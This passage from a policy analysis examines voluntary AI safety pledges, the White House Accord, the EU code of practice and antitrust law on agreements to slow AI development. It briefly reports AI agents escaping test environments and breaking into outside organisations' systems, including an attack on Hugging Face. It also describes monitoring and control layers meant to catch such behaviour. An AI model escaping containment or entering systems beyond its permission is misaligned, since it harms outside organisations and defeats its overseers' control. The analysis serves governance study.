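These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some companies therefore probably scored low because they disclosed little, rather than because they broke a commitment. But Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own accounts, so a company could also pass a test by describing a practice it barely followed.

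The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and they might have done the same work without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report, perhaps after six months, what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

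The wording also left large gaps. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4 and none of the promises would apply. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Some promises hardly suited the companies making them, since a firm that mostly doesn't build models has few model weights to protect.

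The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Several signatories, including xAI, published or updated frameworks around the time of the Paris summit. Some others missed the deadline, and the commitments set no penalty for doing so.

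A promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to keep than a promise to publish a document. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, which gave nobody the authority to object when the company later dropped its own pledge to pause.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that seventeen Chinese developers, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed similar safety commitments in December 2024, and that five more signed an updated version in July 2025. The signatories promised to assess the safety of their models before releasing them to the public. Chinese rules had already required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023, so part of the pledge repeated existing law. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to replicate themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't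 published the results.

### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

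The Accord sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they don't break into outside systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and oversees any repairs. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which governments might later turn into law.

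President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient to win work.

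*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three conditions for accountability: somebody can observe an organisation's conduct, the organisation has to justify that conduct to a competent body, and that body can impose consequences. The 2023 commitments met the first condition only partly and the other two not at all. The Accord does better on the first two because it adds an auditor and a board committee. But the committee belongs to the company it oversees, and its members may hesitate to delay a product that the company's rivals are about to match.

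The signatories have since agreed to some deadlines. After a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the White House said that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies would also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The White House mentioned no penalty for missing a deadline.

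Signing has brought no visible relief from existing law either. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several leading AI companies. A new group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering whether existing liability law can hold developers responsible for harm. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). If it recommends stricter use of liability law, every developer's exposure will rise. The Accord contains no promise to treat signatories differently.

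The Accord might still protect companies from new legislation. If Congress decides that self-policing is enough, all developers would avoid new legislation, including Microsoft and Amazon. The temptation to free ride on this protection is weak at the moment because the threat of legislation is weak. The administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation. The Accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so it avoids the temptation to speed up that makes a pledge fail in Gan's model.

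### What the EU offers signatories

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not the company signs a voluntary agreement. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. Every provider must publish a summary of the content used to train its models, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission about them and reduce any systemic risks, such as someone using the models to help make biological weapons.

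The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they meet these duties. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a company must define tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. It must estimate when its models might pass the highest tier, and it must report serious incidents. According to Zhang and colleagues, the reporting deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting an incident doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing.

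Companies that sign the code must still follow the law, but the Commission has said it will treat them differently in several ways from companies that don't sign.

| | Signatory | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the AI Act | All | All |
| Way of showing compliance | Following the code | Other means, which the company must explain |
| Scrutiny to expect | More trust | More requests for information, and more detailed ones |
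| Treatment from August 2025 to August 2026 | Commission assumes good faith if the company hasn't fully carried out the code | No such assurance |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
| Setting the fine | Commission takes commitments under the code into account | No commitments under the code to consider |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) summarises the Commission's guidelines, which promise more trust to companies that sign the code. The guidelines also suggest that companies that don't sign compare their own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. These companies may therefore still have to study the code closely and answer for each difference.

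When the code came out, the Commission said it wouldn't accuse signatories of violating the Act just because they had not yet carried out every commitment. This first-year leniency gave signatories less of an advantage than it might seem, because the Commission couldn't fine holdouts that year either. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026.

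The rule on fines could matter more. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made in a code of practice when it sets a fine, along with the infringement's seriousness and duration. Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. As an illustration, if the chance of such a fine were 1%, the expected fine would be about €90 million, and a 10% reduction for having signed would be worth about €9 million. The Act doesn't guarantee a reduction, however, or specify that commitments can only lower a fine. A signatory that had knowingly broken the code might not get any credit for having signed it.

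Sources differ on the maximum fine for ignoring a request for information. Christoph gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 3% or €15 million. Article 101 lists this offence with the others under the higher limit, so Mondaq appears to be right.

The code is a weaker safe harbour than the American children's privacy programmes, because following it doesn't settle whether a company has complied with the law. A signatory may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still ask questions, test the model and find an infringement. The code also doesn't protect signatories from lawsuits by people their models harm. This keeps enforcement against signatories strong but gives companies less reason to join.

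### Who signed and who refused

By February 2026 the code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). That month the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on these models, set up a group for signatories to discuss how to apply the code. Membership may be a modest benefit in itself, since members can influence how the office interprets vague terms.

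Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. If the code does go beyond the Act, signatories take on duties that other developers can lawfully avoid. The Commission presents the code as a way to meet the Act's duties, so it and Meta disagree about whether signing adds duties beyond those in the Act.

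xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the other two, and said it would show compliance with the Act's transparency and copyright rules by other means. Chinese developers were also largely absent from the list.

Since the law applies to everyone, the earlier condition for joining needs a small change. A holdout that intends to obey the Act has compliance costs of its own, so only the difference between the two routes counts:

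E_out − E_in > (C_code − C_alone) + A

Suppose that complying alone (C_alone) costs a company 20 and complying through the code (C_code) costs 22. If staying out brings no competitive gain, lighter scrutiny worth 3 is enough to make the company sign. Another company might expect the code to cost 35 because it reads the Act more narrowly, and it would then need relief worth more than 15. This could explain why a mild inducement attracted most of the large developers but not Meta.

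The same figures show how little the code adds by itself. The first company spends 22 on compliance but would have spent 20 anyway, so at most 2 is due to the code and the rest is due to the Act. If a company thought it could ignore the Act without being caught, C_alone would fall to zero, and the company would sign only if the relief were worth more than 22. The safe harbour therefore depends on the Commission enforcing the law against companies that don't sign.

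### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, test a model with the help of independent experts, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Before giving such an order, it may hold a formal dialogue in which the company offers commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. Both signatories and companies that refused to sign the code can settle this way.

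The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. One set of questions was about safety: how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The other was about copyright and training data.

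Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had not sent the safety questions to some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. She said the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions. AIAL, a research group on AI accountability in Dublin, had found 39 of these summaries earlier that month and thought about 20 more were missing, according to its post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

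Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer a request from the Commission, the Commission can send a second one, and that a fine becomes possible only after that. Refusing is therefore worse for a company than answering, but one that wants to gain time can probably do so without much risk.

In October Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's hacking incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The office acted because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report.

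Two weaknesses reduce the exposure that the code is supposed to relieve. The first is that the Act may not cover testing, which is when both incidents happened. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If a court agreed with the lawyers, developers would face much less exposure for what they do with unreleased models, which may be their most dangerous ones.

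The second is capacity. The AI Office employs around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and only some of them oversee general-purpose models. Christoph cites a report recommending at least 160 staff for that task alone by 2030. The Commission also took months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model after the United States imposed export controls. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, has called for more staff and for political backing against outside pressure. Most of the large developers are American, and Washington has previously objected to European investigations of American technology companies.

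### Whether signatories have had easier treatment

The public record does not show that signatories have fared better than holdouts. The Commission declined to publish the list of companies it questioned or say which countries they were in, as Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* noted in September. Without that list, outsiders cannot count the signatories and holdouts that received questions or compare the lengths of their questionnaires.

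The few known cases suggest that signing the code doesn't prevent a company from receiving a request. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it, including its safety chapter, and both received requests. This is consistent with the guidelines, which promised signatories more trust but not immunity from questions. An attack on another company is also a good reason to question any company, whether or not it has signed.

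Meta would be the most useful comparison. It refused to sign the code, and Borak lists its models, along with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, among those involved in the hacking incidents that preceded the requests. If Meta had received longer or more frequent questions than the other two about a similar incident, that would be some evidence that the Commission treats signatories differently. But the Commission has named only OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta didn't immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it. Meta may have received a request in private, or the Commission may have considered its incident less serious.

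The criteria that Virkkunen gave also do not directly depend on signing. The Commission left some companies out of the safety questions because it was already talking to them, and sent copyright questions to those that had published nothing or had failed to reply. Signatories are probably more likely to be in close dialogue with the AI Office, so the code may help indirectly, but a non-signatory that replied to the Commission could have received the same treatment. The Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as its "first tool of choice" for providers generally, so its patience looks more like protection for the whole industry than a benefit for signatories.

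Dialogue may also delay a formal request rather than prevent it. In early September a Commission spokesman said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. By mid-October Virkkunen had confirmed the formal requests to both companies.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. He says the AI Office's requests show that it now expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. He also reports that the office asked extra questions of providers whose models pose systemic risks, because the Act gives them extra duties.

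### Why companies sign

The largest American developers have not shown more interest in the EU code than in pledges that offer no protection, which suggests that protection is not the main reason for signing.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
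| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Signed one chapter | Signed |
| Relief promised to signatories | None | None | Lighter scrutiny | None |

Meta signed all three pledges that offered no protection and refused the only one that did. It evidently thought the relief promised by the code was too small to justify the burden of complying. Pledges without protection can attract signatures because nobody enforces them. A company can sign, do as much as suits it, and face no penalty for leaving the rest undone.

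Reputation probably explains much of the support for those pledges. A company that signs at the White House gets good publicity and may keep the government's goodwill, which can be valuable to a developer that sells to the state. Anthropic had a particular reason to want better relations with the government after its exclusion from the Pentagon. But concern for reputation doesn't persuade every company to sign. Meta publicly refused the EU code, and Microsoft attended the Accord meeting without signing.

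The duties that companies already had to meet best explain why they signed the EU code. Every large developer that sells in Europe must comply with the Act, and the code provides a ready-made way to do so. Most of them had also promised safety frameworks in Seoul, so the safety chapter required something they had already started to write. This explanation is consistent with xAI's choice to sign only the safety chapter, since it had published a safety framework. The American state laws that now require similar frameworks may help keep companies in the code, but they can't explain why companies joined in the summer of 2025, because California's law came that September and New York's in December.

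Protection may still have persuaded undecided companies to sign. Under the revised condition, a small amount of relief is enough when following the code costs a company little more than complying on its own. This effect is hard to detect from the list of signatories, because reputation and existing duties would have led nearly the same companies to sign without protection.

The Commission could make the effect of signing easier to see by publishing how many requests it sends to signatories and non-signatories, and how long each group takes to satisfy the Commission. This would also strengthen the incentive to sign. A company deciding today can rely only on the guidelines for assurance that non-signatories will face closer scrutiny, and the two recipients of requests it can identify are both signatories.

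## Protection from competition law for agreements to slow AI development

In a pacing agreement, AI companies would promise one another to build new models more slowly, which American competition law may forbid. The companies that signed the EU code or the White House Accord promised to test and protect their models, but made no such promise to one another. Since September 2026, AI companies, regulators and legislators have argued over whether pacing agreements need an exemption.

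### Why a slowdown may count as a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever their motives or effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing each agreement's benefits for competition against its harm.

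An agreement whose only purpose is to make competitors produce less is illegal per se. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could put an agreement to slow AI development in this category, since it limits how good competitors' products are or how soon they appear. If five carmakers agreed to delay their new models until June, buyers would have only the old ones until then. An agreement among five AI developers to delay their models would take the same form, though they might have a better reason for it.

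Arguing that an agreement to slow AI development improves safety may not protect it under US antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert argues that the ruling may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

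Developers could reply that longer testing gives customers a better product, which courts recognise as a benefit. This reply is presumably stronger for faults that hurt a developer's own customers than for dangers to outsiders, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Holland & Knight expects a court to treat companies much more favourably if they jointly fund safety research but set their own development schedules than if they agree to slow development. Such a research agreement would be useful, but each company could still develop AI as fast as it liked.

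### Sharing a warning or agreeing on a date

Suppose a developer discovers that someone is copying its model by sending it millions of questions from fake accounts. It warns four rivals, and they block the same accounts. All five still decide for themselves what to build and when to sell it.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement concerned technical information, such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it. It did not cover prices, costs, output or strategic plans, which include release dates.

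Much of what AI developers might want to discuss lies between these two cases. The risks in the table are rough estimates based on the two law firms' analyses.

| What developers do together | What each still decides alone | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and security flaws | Its products, speed and release dates | Low |
| Pay for joint safety research | Its speed and release dates | Fairly low |
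| Share test results for unreleased models | Its speed and release dates, but with knowledge of its rivals' plans | Moderate |
| Agree on release dates or limits on computing power | Little that affects the race | High |

Sharing information can slow development without any agreement. If a warning convinces each developer that its own next model is unsafe, each can lawfully delay it. Two firms may even hold back because each sees the other doing so, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a developer that depends on its rivals' restraint will want some assurance from them, and a court could treat an exchange of assurances as an agreement.

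### Protections that already exist

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. A venture that notifies the government in time also has to pay a successful plaintiff only for actual losses, instead of the usual triple damages. Five developers could use the Act for a joint laboratory that studied how to test AI systems. But the Act generally doesn't cover a promise to restrict research outside the venture, so it would not protect an agreement to slow development. Holland & Knight describes the Act's protection as only partial.

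Companies can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In September, Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's Antitrust Division, invited AI developers to bring their concerns to the department, which was reportedly considering new guidance.

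A favourable letter would remove much of the risk of a lawsuit by the federal government, at least until the department changed its position. Customers and state attorneys general could still sue, because an agency can only explain how it will use its own discretion, and only Congress can create an exemption from the Sherman Act. Courts may still find an agency's guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq's article.

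### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They filed in a federal court in northern California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They claim that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow AI development. That day Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it.

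The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signatories asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs argue that they were harmed because subscriptions are worth less if the models behind them improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

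The plaintiffs' first difficulty is proving an agreement. Competitors who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily promised each other anything, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself to support such a claim. Anthropic also committed to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Still, a chief executive publicly invited rivals to slow down and they publicly agreed within hours, which gives the plaintiffs more evidence than silence would have.

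The second is to measure the loss, which is hard because nobody knows how good the models would otherwise have become. If a hypothetical slowdown cost each of ten million subscribers $12 worth of service, their total loss would be $120 million, which a court would triple to $360 million. With a 10% chance of losing the case, the expected liability would be $36 million, before legal fees.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and send its part to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge denied the request to separate, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling doesn't decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

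### What an exemption changes for participants and holdouts

An exemption removes a legal risk that only participants face, so it does not make staying out any less attractive. In the example of five developers competing for customers, each gets 10 if all five join, but if one stays out, it gets 28 and the other four get 3 each.

If each participant also faces an antitrust exposure of 12, each would end with −2 even if all five joined, so there is no agreement. An exemption removes that exposure, and four developers can again profitably slow down together. The fifth still does 18 better by staying out than by joining.

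A smaller antitrust exposure can keep a participant from leaving the agreement (this reference's own calculation). If the exposure is 5 and one of the five participants leaves, the other four would each have a payoff of −2, so they would disband. The fifth therefore stays, because its payoff is 5 as a member and zero if the agreement collapses.

| Antitrust exposure of each participant | Developers in the self-enforcing group |
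|---|---|
| Less than 3 | 4 |
| Between 3 and 10 | 5 |
| More than 10 | None |

An exemption would thus reduce participation from five to four in the middle case, because the other members could then carry on without the fifth. This shows that an exemption can allow an agreement without making anyone want to stay in it. It doesn't justify leaving every safety agreement open to lawsuits, because the legal risk keeps the fifth member in only if the other four really would disband and nobody misjudges the risk.

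However, an exemption may help participants enforce a pacing agreement. American courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that violate antitrust law, so participants in an illegal one would have little chance of successfully suing a member that broke it. A lawful agreement could let the other members collect fines from any member in breach.

### The Senate bill

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, before Amodei's essay. The bill would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks. It would also exempt them when they "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce those risks by delaying or limiting the development, training, testing, release or use of AI, which directly covers a pacing agreement.

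The agreement would have to concern at least one of the risks that the bill defines:

- theft, development or use of AI by certain foreign adversaries in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantial help in making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
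- AI that improves itself, or helps other AI to do so, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
- certain weaknesses that expose AI systems to unauthorised access

Developers could therefore agree to wait because a model might escape their control, but not because it might put people out of work.

Before starting a delay, the companies must send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need the division's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period. The government must keep the notice from the public, so customers and companies outside the agreement might never learn what the participants promised.

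If someone sued, each company claiming the exemption would bear the burden of proving that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill allows other purposes to account for no more than an insubstantial part of the action. This could be difficult to prove, because when everyone waits, a developer that is behind its rivals gains time to catch up and one that is short of computing power saves money. An email welcoming either advantage could damage a company's defence.

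The exemption would therefore reduce antitrust exposure without removing it. A participant that thought it had a 20% chance of failing to prove its purpose would keep about a fifth of its original exposure. An American exemption also wouldn't protect the companies from competition law in the European Union.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase security risks overall. An agreement might do this if careful developers waited while a careless holdout took the lead. The court would then be judging safety more than competition, and it would need evidence about what holdouts were doing.

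*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) says that the bill explicitly prohibits price fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts. But the bill's list of exclusions limits only the clause on sharing information, not the clause on delay. Companies still couldn't use a delay as cover for fixing prices, because the delay would then serve a purpose the clause doesn't cover. It is less clear whether they could use the clause to exclude a company that refuses to join the delay.

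The press release presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and never mentions delaying AI. It quotes many supporters, including some from Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, who praise the sharing of threat information. Their support for the bill is weak evidence that they would back an exemption for a slowdown.

### Latta's amendment in the House

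Representative Bob Latta had offered a similar text in June as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. His version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), differs from the later Senate bill in its wording on delay. It would let companies share information and help one another if they do so only for "coordinating strategies" to reduce risks by delaying or limiting AI, but it does not say that they may enter into an agreement.

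On a narrow reading, developers could discuss a joint delay, but customers could still sue over the delay itself. On a broad reading, the exemption covers both the discussion and the delay, because companies can hardly coordinate strategies without agreeing on something. The amendment also requires advance notice of "the proposed coordinated delay", which suggests that Latta expected a delay to follow the talks. The broad reading fits the amendment's purpose better, but American courts usually interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly, so a developer would want clearer wording before giving up months of sales.

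| | Senate bill | Latta's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct that the delay clause exempts | Coordination and agreements | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies |
| Who receives advance notice | Head of the Antitrust Division | Attorney General and FTC |
| Who must prove good faith and purpose | The companies | The companies |
| Excludes price fixing and boycotts | Only in the clause on sharing information | Only in the clause on sharing information |
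| Ways to lose protection | The companies fail to prove their purpose, or the Attorney General shows that overall risk would probably rise | The companies fail to prove their purpose, or either agency decides that they are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition |

The last difference could matter as much as the wording on delay. Under Latta's amendment, the Attorney General or the FTC can remove the immunity, whereas under the Senate bill a court decides. Two years into a pacing agreement, a new FTC chair could decide that the agreement was unreasonable and expose every participant to lawsuits. Developers that foresee this will value the protection less from the start.

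Neither text requires participants to do safety work during a delay, sets a penalty for breaking the agreement, or places any burden on a developer that refuses to join.

### Where the exemption stands in Congress

Senators also tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, Gold reported in September (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

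Legislators had not settled the final text of the defence bill by 1 December, so the exemption was not law and the final version might not include it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a late push to add limits on chip exports to China, supported by the leaders of both parties in the House. If the bill passes without the exemption, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress that meets in January 2027, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

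### Who wants an exemption and who doesn't

Amodei wrote that the government should mediate between AI companies "or at least enable" them to talk, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for talks alone would not cover the much broader coordination his essay proposed. As Holland & Knight summarises it, companies might jointly limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they run, and the use of AI to improve AI. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

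OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, by contrast, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The two companies may disagree less than it seems, because existing law probably permits the talks that Lehane described but probably not the joint limits that Amodei proposed.

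The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In his view, they want barriers against new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, likewise objected to a small group of companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

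A pacing agreement alone does the opposite of what Ferguson fears, because developers that slow down give newcomers time to catch up. It protects large companies only if newcomers must also slow down or face a disadvantage for staying out. A participants-only safe harbour is meant to present newcomers with that choice, by leaving developers that don't join legally exposed. This exposure can persuade a holdout to join, but it can also keep a small company out of the market. A legislature could limit this harm by imposing the exposure only on developers of the most powerful models and letting every developer join on the same terms.

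Two former officials also see no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, argues that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that the law already allows genuine cooperation on security. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, points out that existing laws on dangerous products apply to AI. If those laws made unsafe development expensive enough, each company would have its own reason to slow down without an agreement. However, companies' legal exposure for AI is not yet large or certain enough to have this effect.

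Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's collection opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another warned that new technology could make an exemption written by Congress obsolete, whereas an agency can more easily change or withdraw its guidance. These arguments are good where developers want to share information but weaker for a joint slowdown, because a company has little reason to risk triple damages by relying on guidance that an agency can easily withdraw.

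### Having the government in the room

Some critics object less to a slowdown than to companies arranging it in private. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer in the subscribers' lawsuit, warned against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" among powerful companies. One of the Chamber's contributors wants the government to regulate advanced AI in advance instead. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) describes the request for an exemption as "a ruse" and calls for a clear structure for any safety talks.

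Officials who attend such talks can object when companies stray from safety to prices or customers, but their presence doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly bought surplus petrol to support its price. The Court held that even if government employees had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it, the companies had no immunity, because they had not followed the approval procedure set by Congress.

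The White House Accord's signatories plan to develop common standards. If those standards included a slowdown, President Trump's support would not protect the companies from a lawsuit. An official would need authority from Congress to approve the agreement.

### Refusing to deal with holdouts

An exemption puts no pressure on holdouts, so participants may be tempted to pressure them directly. For example, several large AI developers rent out computing power and could agree not to serve a developer that refused to slow down. Antitrust lawyers call this a group boycott or joint refusal to deal, and it can be illegal even when the stated reason is safety.

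The Supreme Court considered a close parallel in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A maker of gas burners complained that an industry association had unfairly refused its product a seal of approval, and that gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for it. The Court allowed the case to proceed, because an agreement to cut off a competitor's supply could violate the Sherman Act even if the victim was too small for its loss to affect the wider market. Courts have since treated some joint refusals more leniently, but they are stricter when the participants control something a competitor needs, as suppliers of computing power may.

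A boycott is also more likely than a delay to lead to a lawsuit. A delay would cause millions of subscribers to lose a little each, but a boycotted developer could lose its whole business and would have a strong reason to sue. If its losses came to $500 million, triple damages would be $1.5 billion.

It is unclear whether the proposed exemptions would protect participants who boycott a holdout. Both rule out boycotts under the clause on sharing information but don't mention them under the clause on delay. The Senate bill's delay clause covers agreements to limit the development of AI without specifying whose, so participants might argue that it lets them withhold computing power from a holdout. They would then have to prove that reducing risk was their exclusive purpose. In the five-developer example, the holdout takes 3 from each participant, so shutting it out would also bring them business,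 and a court would probably find that motive hard to ignore.

Each supplier may still decide on its own to refuse a customer it considers reckless. But if several suppliers refused the same customer soon after discussing it at a safety meeting, a court might infer that they had agreed to do so. Expelling a member for breaking a pacing agreement could raise a similar problem if membership gave access to something valuable, such as shared computing power.

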